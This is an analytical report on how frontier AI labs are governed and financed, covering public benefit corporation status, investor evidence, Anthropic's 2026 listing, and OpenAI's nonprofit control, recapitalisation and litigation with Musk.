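An ordinary corporation's board can sometimes refuse a takeover. In 2011, a Delaware court let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas company, block a bid of $70 a share that they considered too low. About five years later, a rival bought Airgas for $143 a share. The legal scholars Antony Page and Robert Katz have argued that Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, also had strong enough defences to refuse Unilever's takeover in 2000, though it is usually cited as a company whose duty to shareholders forced it to sell.

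Directors have less freedom when they openly put something else ahead of shareholders. In 2010, the founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist told a Delaware court that they had adopted a takeover defence to protect the site's culture of community service from eBay, which owned about 28% of the company. The court struck down the defence, holding that people who choose a for-profit corporation must accept the duties that come with it. The founders would have had a much better argument if Craigslist had been a PBC.

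Delaware's 2025 amendment to section 144 has since given ordinary boards more protection. It can shield a sale of control if disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Cook wrote that he would almost certainly have dismissed the MPower case on this ground too. The directors might therefore have won even if MPower had been an ordinary corporation.

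Ann Lipton, a corporate law professor, doubts that the PBC form adds anything beyond a public declaration. "It doesn't actually have any real enforcement power behind it," she told reporters in January 2025. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon similarly describe the form as more of a signal than an obligation, because shareholders keep ultimate power over the company.

Lipton is right about enforcement, and the MPower case supports her, since the safe harbour defeated even shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock. But she goes too far in saying that the declaration is the only reason to choose the form. Suppose a lab's directors believe a model would make money even after any lawsuits and bad publicity, but want to withhold it because strangers would get hurt. The directors of a PBC can put that reason in the minutes, while those of an ordinary corporation would be tempted to invent a business reason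 because the true one could be evidence of bad faith.

The legal protection a public benefit corporation gives directors helps only if they already want to refuse a more profitable option. It matters most in a sale, when an ordinary corporation's board has the least freedom, and much less in everyday decisions about research or product launches. Investor reactions aside, the form costs most young labs little and protects against an unlikely lawsuit.

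### How xAI dropped the status

Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest case of an AI lab giving up benefit corporation status, which it held in Nevada from April 2023 to May 2024. Its stated purpose, to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment", was so broad that almost any company could claim it. Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's, and The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* describes a yearly assessment and a published report.

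xAI did not announce that it had ended its benefit corporation status, and the change did not become public knowledge until August 2025. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI still described itself to the court as a benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI in November 2024. In January 2025, Cyprus Mail still listed xAI beside Anthropic as an example of an AI company with this form.

The episode shows that benefit corporation status is worth little as a public declaration if the company can withdraw it without telling the public. For 15 months, xAI got whatever credit the label brought without any of the duties. It is unclear whether xAI misled the court on purpose or its lawyers did not know about the change.

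An unlisted Delaware lab could also drop its benefit corporation status without announcing it. It would have to file the charter amendment with the state, where anyone can order a copy, so funders and partners who care about a lab's status should check the filed charter rather than the website. They can also ask for a contract that requires notice before any change. A listed lab such as Anthropic would find it much harder to drop the status unnoticed, because it would have to publish documents asking its shareholders to vote on the change.

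### What B Corp certification would add

B Corp certification would require a lab to undergo an outside assessment, which Delaware law does not. B Lab, which grants the certification, reviews each certified company every few years and publishes information about it. A Delaware corporation generally has to become a PBC to keep the certification, so a lab that is already a PBC has met that requirement.

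No frontier lab appears to be a certified B Corp. The public would learn little about the main risks of AI from certification, because B Lab did not design its standards to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether a lab could control it. A lab that treats its staff well and runs on clean power could still release a dangerous model.

Certification also depends on shareholders' continued support. The online marketplace Etsy was a certified B Corp when it listed in 2015, and it intended to become a PBC. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon recount that after Etsy missed its earnings targets, activist shareholders forced it to give up its certification and its plan to become a PBC.

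Delaware's option for outside certification allows certifiers other than B Lab. A lab's charter could require an independent group with expertise in testing AI models to audit the lab's safety work every year and publish the findings. That would cost more than a B Corp review and might embarrass the company, but it would give shareholders and the public some evidence about the specific benefit named in the charter.

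## How investors respond to benefit-corporation status

Because a PBC's directors may give up profit for a public benefit, investors have reason to expect lower average returns and to pay less for its shares or buy something else. For a lab that needs billions of dollars, even a small discount on its shares could cost more than any lawsuit.

Shareholders may also find a PBC's managers harder to judge. If a lab falls $200 million short of its revenue target and the chief executive blames extra safety testing, shareholders can't easily tell whether the testing was worthwhile or an excuse for bad management. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, take this worry seriously, citing Nevada, which gave managers more freedom to pursue aims other than shareholder wealth. Bennett, Stulz and Wang found that listed companies there had weaker governance and invested less afterwards.

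Chen and Mezzanotti favour the view that benefit-corporation status helps founders with a mission find investors who share it. Any founder can claim to care about the public, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A purpose written into the charter is somewhat more believable, because the company needs a shareholder vote to remove it. Fund managers can also point to the charter when clients want their money to do some good.

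### What happened to Delaware's PBCs

To test these views, Chen and Mezzanotti identified every PBC registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. They found more than 6,000, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. They then matched the names to a database of deals by venture capital firms, which pool money from pension funds, universities and rich families to buy shares in young companies.

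Of the PBCs that started between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other new Delaware companies. This doubling is the paper's headline result, but it exaggerates the advantage of starting as a PBC because the 11.2% includes companies that began in another form and switched, in many cases after investors had already bought in. When those companies are excluded and only companies that started in the same year are compared, the gap shrinks from 5.6 percentage points to 2.9, which means a new PBC was about 50% more likely to raise venture capital than another new company.

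The gap is nearly the same, at 2.7 points, when Chen and Mezzanotti also compare companies in the same industry and state. These controls are rough, because a language model had to guess both from each company's name and founding year. In a check against known companies, it got the industry right 72% of the time and the state 79%. Leaving out deals that involved impact investors, who openly seek a social benefit as well as a return, reduces the gap to 2.1 points, so conventional investors were not avoiding PBCs either.

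PBCs raised an average of $20.3 million per deal, against $18.8 million for other companies. They also did at least as well afterwards. About 4% of all the venture deals led to a stock market listing, and the chance was 3.4 percentage points higher for a PBC than for another company that the same investor backed in the same industry and year. A few companies with many investors may account for much of this surprisingly large difference, because the calculation counts each investor in a deal separately. Chen and Mezzanotti claim only that investors were not buying weak companies to look virtuous, not that PBC status caused the success.

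### Why some investors like the form

Companies that converted to PBCs offer a different kind of evidence, because the business stays the same when the legal form changes. Chen and Mezzanotti found 943 such companies, and 372 of them also raised venture capital. Nearly 80% of those 372 converted in the same quarter as their first venture round or later. Venture investors can usually veto a conversion, so those who had already invested must at least have tolerated it.

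The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies tend to raise venture capital when they are young, so most of what they ever do comes afterwards. The sample would also exclude any company whose investors refused to let it convert. The timing of the conversions is better evidence. Almost 12% happened in the same quarter as the first investment, about twice the share in any nearby quarter, which suggests that some investors and founders agreed on the change as part of the deal.

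Two further tests address whether investors want PBCs for their social aims or because they expect PBCs to make more money. In the first, Chen and Mezzanotti compared venture firms before and after the firms raised a fund whose stated goals included social impact. After raising one, a firm was about 13 percentage points more likely to invest in at least one PBC in a given year. A firm that wanted PBCs only for their returns would have had no reason to wait for such a fund. But a firm might raise an impact fund because it has already decided to invest in PBCs, so the fund may not have caused its interest in them.

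The second test uses a policy change that venture firms did not choose. Between 2021 and 2024, 21 states told their public funds to ignore environmental, social and governance (ESG) concerns when investing. Public pension funds supply more than 30% of the money that venture firms raise. After a state adopted such a policy, the share of its venture deals that went to PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, compared with a national average of about 1.2%. The share of start-ups that became PBCs also fell by 0.9 points, compared with an average of 1.4%. State policies in favour of ESG had no visible effect, though most of them were weak.

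This is good evidence that investors' tastes matter, but it comes from places with few PBCs. The nine places with at least 15 venture-backed PBCs, including California and New York, are home to 79% of the total, and none of them adopted an anti-ESG policy. The fall in venture deals is also only marginally statistically significant. We can infer little from either result about a San Francisco lab that raises money worldwide.

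If Chen and Mezzanotti are right about investors' tastes, a founder can't count on the advantage lasting. New PBC registrations in Delaware fell from a peak of about 700 in 2020 to about 400 in 2023, as enthusiasm for socially minded investing faded.

### Smaller rounds in an earlier study

An earlier study, *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021), is less encouraging about how much money a PBC can raise. It identified 295 Delaware PBCs that raised over $2.5 billion in 707 rounds between 2013 and 2019, and compared these rounds with other deals by the same investors. The PBC rounds were slightly smaller than the others among very young companies and much smaller among older ones.

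| Stage | Median round, PBC | Median round, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (a short programme for new start-ups) | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Early venture | $4.5 million | $7.1 million |
| Later venture | $5 million | $21 million |

The last row should worry an AI lab most, because a lab's costs grow so quickly. But it is based on only 75 PBC deals, from a time when PBCs were new and few large companies had become one. Dorff and colleagues suggest that investors may have limited their risk by investing less, but say other explanations are possible.

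Chen and Mezzanotti's finding of similar deal sizes does not really contradict this. They report averages, which a few huge rounds can raise, and the period they study includes the venture boom of 2021. Anthropic's first round that year, for $124 million, was six times their average for a PBC. For a typical founder the medians are probably the better guide, though they describe the market of several years ago.

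Dorff and colleagues also found that nine of the top ten investors in PBCs, measured by the size of the rounds they joined, were conventional firms, including Google Ventures, SoftBank and Andreessen Horowitz. One explanation is that such investors don't care much about the legal form. Venture firms had far more money to invest than in the 1990s, but the number of outstanding companies had not grown to match, so investors who find one may accept a PBC charter as they would a slightly higher price. A more cynical explanation is that investors expect the company to enjoy the goodwill and pursue profit anyway, since hardly anyone enforces the duty to report on the public benefit.

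### What happens to the mission after the money arrives

Investors can weaken a company's mission even when they like it. In *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*, Aguirre (2025) attributes this to how venture funds work. A fund usually has about ten years to sell its shares and return the money to its backers. Around 6% of investments produce about 60% of the returns, so the fund wants every company to try to become one of those few. A company that grows slowly and makes a steady profit disappoints the fund, even if it does a lot of good.

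Aguirre spent more than five years studying six start-ups with social goals and conducted about 150 interviews. One of the start-ups, the software company Buffer, had taken only $3.5 million from investors, for about 6% of its shares, and had given them no board seat. Its founder chose steady growth and good working conditions, which led to conflict with the main investor. Buffer eventually spent $3.3 million, about half its cash, to buy out nearly all its venture investors. Another company, which Aguirre calls Pantry Mate, had chosen an investor committed to social goals but still laid off its head of sustainability, and the investor objected.

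These cases make investor pressure plausible, but they can't show whether a PBC charter reduces it, because only one of the six companies was a PBC and none tried to list its shares. Aguirre also describes Plum Organics, a baby-food maker that was both a PBC and a certified B Corp. It gave up its certification a few years after Campbell Soup bought it, so this is another case in which the legal form did not keep the mission from weakening.

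Aguirre's argument is compatible with Chen and Mezzanotti's, because an investor can choose a company for its mission and still need it to grow faster than the mission allows. At an AI lab, this conflict would probably be over release dates. A lab that delays a model for six months of testing may lose customers to a rival just before it needs to raise its next funding round.

### Whether the findings apply to AI labs

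The studies of start-ups are only a rough guide to how investors respond to frontier labs. Founders choose their own legal form, and those who choose a PBC may differ in ways that investors notice, such as contacts or reputation. Chen and Mezzanotti's controls cannot account for those differences.

Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 were also far larger, raising about 5,800 times as much as the average PBC deal in Dorff and colleagues' sample. The deals they counted over seven years totaled $2.5 billion, which would have paid for about three weeks of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

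Investors with social aims could not fund a frontier lab by themselves. Dorff and colleagues cite an estimate that impact investors managed $502 billion worldwide in 2018. That is little more than half of Anthropic's compute commitments. A frontier lab therefore also needs investors who mainly want a return, or companies with their own commercial reasons to invest. Google, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, bought about $10 billion of its shares in November, and Broadcom, which supplies it with equipment, bought about $1 billion (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). Neither company needed to care about the charter to have a reason to invest. Scarcity explains these investments better than shared ideals do, because only a handful of companies can build frontier models.

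The largest sums that labs have raised show no clear pattern by legal form.

| Company | Form at the time | Money raised | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Ordinary corporation | $6 billion | May 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary corporation | $3 billion in two rounds | September 2024 and April 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | $2 billion | July 2025 |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit's control | $110 billion | Early 2026 |
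| SpaceX, which had bought xAI | Ordinary corporation | $75 billion | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | PBC | $117.6 billion | November 2026 |

The closest to a fair comparison is between Safe Superintelligence, an ordinary corporation, and Thinking Machines, a PBC. Former leaders of OpenAI founded both, and both raised billions before they had a product. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025 and Thinking Machines at $12 billion in July. The $20 billion difference shouldn't be attributed to legal form, because Safe Superintelligence also had Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and a plan to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Andreessen Horowitz invested in both labs, so it evidently had no rule against either form.

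Comparing one company before and after a change of form is not much more informative. As a benefit corporation, xAI had raised about $135 million by December 2023. In May 2024 it dropped the status and announced a $6 billion round, more than 40 times as much. But xAI had also released its first chatbot in the meantime, and investors were investing heavily in AI generally. That March, Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic, a PBC. OpenAI's investors pressed it to restructure before it became a PBC, but this shows only that they preferred a PBC to its earlier, more unusual structure.

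To isolate the effect of legal form, a researcher would need many labs with similar founders, products and timing that differed only in their charters, but there are perhaps ten frontier labs in the world. The table shows that a lab with PBC status can raise very large sums, but not whether Anthropic would have raised 5% more without that status.

### Listed PBCs before Anthropic

Shareholders in listed companies have accepted the form too. When the software company Veeva Systems proposed to become a PBC in 2021, about 99% of the votes cast supported it. Chen and Mezzanotti report that no venture-backed PBC has converted back to an ordinary corporation before or around its stock market listing. Bankers would probably have advised companies to convert if they had expected PBC status to put off many investors.

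This evidence is of little use for judging the years after a listing, when a company is more likely to disappoint its shareholders. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds, a PBC, almost doubled on their first day of trading in 2021 and later lost more than 90% of their value. But the company had falling sales and heavy losses, which would have hurt the shares under any legal form. With only a few dozen listed PBCs, most of them small, it is hard to separate any effect of PBC status from ordinary business results.

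### How the market priced Anthropic

Anthropic's listing was by far the largest test of investors' appetite for a public benefit corporation. The company marketed its shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that demand was strong even though the company reserved up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors.

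Accounts differ on how much Anthropic raised. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports a record $81.3 billion, the value of the 980 million shares in the main offering. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders selling their shares. The $117.6 billion total excludes that $2 billion and adds $26 billion from the private sale and about $12 billion from extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

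Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They ended the day at just over $97, while American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day the shares fell almost to the offering price before closing at $88.91, 7% above it.

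A price above the marketed range shows that investors didn't generally refuse to buy, but PBC status may still have lowered the price. A 5% reduction in Anthropic's value would leave shareholders about $75 billion poorer, yet nobody could detect it in a share price that fell 20% between its first trade and the close on the second day. Most buyers also got little say over the board, so any discount might reflect their limited voting power instead of the balancing duty.

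Investors could put a figure on one public commitment. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. A 5% stake would be worth $75 billion if the company were valued at $1.5 trillion. If the company issues new shares for the fund, every other shareholder's stake will shrink by about 5%. Buyers knew of the pledge and still paid more than the company had first asked.

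Some analysts were very optimistic. The investment bank Needham began its coverage with a buy rating and a $150 price target (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Commentators who wrote about the company's structure mostly worried that profit would take priority over its mission. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics doubt the commitment to safety will survive the listing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether the people who can pause a release would keep that power if the company missed a revenue target.

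These doubts make the high share price harder to interpret. Some buyers at $83 may have wanted a company that would give up profit for safety, while others may have assumed it never would. Cornell professor Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. If Anthropic withheld a finished model that would have earned $10 billion, and explained why, its value might fall by roughly $10 billion. A fall of $100 billion would suggest that many shareholders had not expected the company to act on its charter.

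## Placing a company under a nonprofit's control, and converting later

A founder who doubts that a benefit corporation's directors will put its mission first can place a nonprofit above the company and let the nonprofit choose the directors. OpenAI has used this structure since 2019. It brought in far more money than donations had, but by 2024 new investors were making their investments conditional on changes to the structure.

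### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money while serving its mission. It created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners share in the profits without running it. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

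Every investor and employee signed a statement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a published set of principles, came before their financial interests, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on payouts or other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI needed this rule from the start because three of the eight directors worked for the company and a fourth, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation that invested in it.

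Unusually, OpenAI capped its investors' profits. A first-round investor could receive at most 100 times the original investment, and any profit above that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who put in $10 million would reach the limit only after the investment had returned $1 billion. Later investors each negotiated their own cap, which OpenAI expected to be lower.

The company raised money quickly. Khosla Ventures joined Hoffman's foundation in the first round, and Microsoft invested its $1 billion separately that July, according to Fortune (2019). According to The Decoder, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2025 and reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of the profits.

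The nonprofit shrank as most of its staff moved to the company. Its yearly spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's nonprofit tax filing for 2024 lists nine directors and one employee. Those directors were supposed to supervise a company that investors valued at $157 billion that October, but they had almost no staff to check what its managers told them.

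### The arithmetic of a cap

A cap matters most to investors who are betting on an unlikely but enormous success. Suppose an early investor thinks a lab has a 90% chance of returning nothing, a 9% chance of returning 20 times the stake and a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times. The expected return is the sum of these multiples, each weighted by its probability:

without a cap: 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.8 times the stake

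with a 100-times cap: 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.8 times the stake

The cap affects the payout in only 1% of cases, but it cuts the investor's expected return on a $10 million stake by about three-quarters, from $118 million to $28 million. The other $90 million is the nonprofit's expected gain, which comes from a 1% chance of receiving $9 billion and a 99% chance of receiving nothing.

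Over ten years, 11.8 times the stake is growth of about 28% a year, and 2.8 times is about 11%. Many venture investors would want more than 11% a year to accept a 90% chance of losing everything. If these odds are close to the real ones, OpenAI's first backers must have cared about the mission as well as the return.

With a cap of 10 times, the same bet would return only the stake on average, and hardly anyone would take it. Yet *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, reports that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". Later investors could accept such a low cap because OpenAI had become less likely to fail, and they were paying a higher price and had less to gain.

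The price paid also explains why a 100-times cap means little to a late investor. Someone who buys in when a lab is worth $1 billion reaches the cap at about $100 billion, a value several AI companies have passed. Someone who buys in at $500 billion would reach it at $50 trillion, well above annual US economic output. Even if this later investor had a one in 10,000 chance of a 200-times return, the cap would lower the expected return by only 1% of the stake. To capture much for the public from late investors, a lab would need a cap of perhaps two or three times, and those investors would oppose it.

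A cap also protects the nonprofit's share only if the rules make the cap hard to raise. In 2023 the Economist reported that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten, steadily reducing the nonprofit's claim on an extraordinary success.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

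Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to do this. No shareholder could outvote it, and no investor went to court to reverse the decision. But the directors depended on people they did not control. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to buy employees' stakes at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many employees stood to lose a lot of money if the sale did not go ahead.

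Over the weekend the board named a new interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. The offer was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned.

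By late Tuesday, Altman had agreed to return under a mostly new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay. Altman and Brockman did not initially regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. The law firm conducting it concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. Altman then rejoined the board. Deseret News (2026) reports that in court in 2026, he blamed "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and denied trying to deceive the directors.

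If the board had refused to back down, it would still have controlled OpenAI's name, models and contracts, but it would have had few employees left. Formal control therefore gave it much less power than the documents suggested. How much less is uncertain, because the directors gave the staff almost no explanation. A board that dismissed a chief executive for hiding a specific safety failure, and published the evidence, might have kept the support of many more employees.

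The board also had no narrower power than replacing the chief executive, which threatened everyone's job and savings at once. An order to delay one model would have given the staff much less reason to revolt.

### Money that depended on restructuring

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. SoftBank reportedly approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment only days before the restructuring closed, on condition that it close (SiliconANGLE, *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake*, 2025).

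OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI dropped the plan in May, under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and proposed a benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

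The SoftBank terms put the nonprofit's directors in a weak position, because they had to settle what the charity would receive knowing that the company they controlled could lose $20 billion if talks ran past December. A founder should avoid taking money on such terms until the charity has its own valuation and regulators have said what they will require.

### The October 2025 recapitalisation

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. It abolished the caps and turned the company into OpenAI Group PBC, whose shareholders all gain in proportion to their holdings. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, slightly less than Microsoft's. OpenAI's chairman valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*), and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's was worth around $135 billion.

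The Foundation also received a warrant that lets it obtain more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This restores some of the claim on an extraordinary success that the nonprofit gave up when the caps were removed.

By late 2026, sales of new shares had reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22.5%. This did not weaken its control, which rests on separate Class N shares. (Anthropic uses the same name for shares that carry no ordinary vote.) Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed just before the closing, the Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds its Class N shares, even if it sells all its ordinary shares.

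The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or issue more Class N shares. With a limited exception for acquisitions, it also needs approval to create any other shares that vote on directors. However, the Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares, so the arrangement lasts only as long as the directors want to keep it.

### What the attorneys general required

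Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted over a year and involved independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. Delaware and California then agreed, with conditions, not to object to the recapitalization.

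The strongest condition requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide a safety or security matter. An ordinary PBC's directors would have to balance the two. This gives OpenAI's directors a clearer duty than Anthropic's charter gives its own, but OpenAI's directors still have to agree that a decision is about safety. They may disagree, for example, about whether delaying a new model is a safety decision or a commercial one.

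A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can also halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The board lacked this narrower power in 2023. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

Other conditions help the states to monitor OpenAI. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a loss of its appointment rights or a move out of the state. Three weeks is not long to review a deal worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the period does not begin until the notice is complete. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The company must also publish a report on its mission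 every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet officials every quarter.

The Foundation can also use the company's research, models and staff without paying, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

That board's independence is the weak point. At the closing, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. California required only that, within a year, one director besides Kolter serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Directors who serve on both must take yearly training about their duty to the mission, partly from the company's chief compliance officer.

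### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

The nonprofit gave up a claim on everything above the caps and received a fixed percentage instead. Which of the two is worth more depends on how successful OpenAI becomes and on the size of the caps, most of which the company never published. The table assumes that the caps entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion of value, and it leaves out the warrant and any later dilution.

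| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $4 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.04 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit is better off with shares until OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion. If the caps had totaled only $500 billion, that threshold would be about $680 billion, far below the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was trying to raise money in December 2026.

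Critics care most about the bottom row. The cap was meant for the case in which AI made its owners richer than any company had before, and the public would now get a much smaller share in that case. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a coalition of more than 60 groups, Eyes on OpenAI, that formed partly out of concern that assets built up for the public would not stay in public use.

OpenAI defends the deal by saying that the nonprofit can now use the money early. Taylor describes the deal as a direct path to major resources before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the very capable AI that OpenAI aims to build. Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades and never been paid. Its old claim was also already losing value as the caps rose, and without new investors the company might never have become valuable enough to exceed them.

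In February 2025 a group led by Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company, which gives some idea of their price. The board refused. Eight months later the Foundation still had control and held shares worth about $130 billion. That was much more than the bid in dollars but a smaller fraction of OpenAI's valuation, which had more than tripled since the last funding round completed before the bid. Musk's offer was equal to 62% of the valuation in that round, and the Foundation ended up with 26% of the company.

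The California agreement relies on the recapitalisation being financially fair to the nonprofit but contains no calculation that an outsider could check. The deal was probably good for the charity if OpenAI becomes a normal, very large company, and bad for it if OpenAI becomes something much bigger. A larger warrant that applied sooner would have reduced the charity's loss if OpenAI becomes much bigger, and would have cost investors little if it becomes a normal, very large company.

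### Whether the nonprofit is really in control

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, by contrast, welcomed a deal that kept a nonprofit in charge while leaving the company free to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

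Weissman overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to impose its judgement by dismissing the chief executive. The board lost within five days, so the episode supports his conclusion better than his own argument does. The new safety powers are more precise and are backed by two attorneys general, so they could work where the dismissal failed. A good test would be whether the committee stops a model that managers want to release and customers are waiting for.

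### What the Foundation does with its wealth

The OpenAI Foundation held $167 billion at the end of 2025, of which $140.2 billion was equity in the company and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes. It gave away $41 million that year, about 0.025% of its wealth. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes awards for work such as AI literacy and mental health support for veterans.

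OpenAI's nonprofit is exempt from the 5% spending rule for private foundations because it still qualifies as a public charity, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. The rule would require a charity with its wealth to spend more than $8 billion a year.

The comparison is a little unfair for 2025, because the Foundation received its shares only two months before the year ended and could not easily sell them. It has since announced plans to give away $1 billion, in addition to its longer-term commitment of $25 billion. That $1 billion is only 0.6% of the 2025 total, so critics will have a stronger case if giving stays at that level once the shares are easier to sell.

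Some of the money should pay for checking AI systems, including OpenAI's. The OpenAI Foundation plans to support independent testing and stronger industry standards through a programme headed by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. Zaremba knows the technology far better than most grant-makers, but the grant recipients' findings about OpenAI would be easier to trust if an outside panel chose who received the grants.

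### Musk's lawsuit and the listing plans

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. Two claims against them and OpenAI reached the jury: breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit one has no right to.

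On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for both claims. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped the leaders do so, or whether Musk had acted unfairly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival, as OpenAI claimed in its defence. The verdict also did not settle OpenAI's argument that Musk's gifts came with no conditions.

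The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline issue was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

OpenAI publicly announced its capped-profit company in 2019, five years before Musk sued. The case shows why a donor who objects to a new structure should get legal advice when the lab announces it. If the donor waits until the company has become valuable, a court may never consider the complaint.

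The verdict also removed an obstacle to listing OpenAI's shares. In September 2026, however, OpenAI ruled out a listing that year, and Altman pointed to the risks of AI (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). He also said that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

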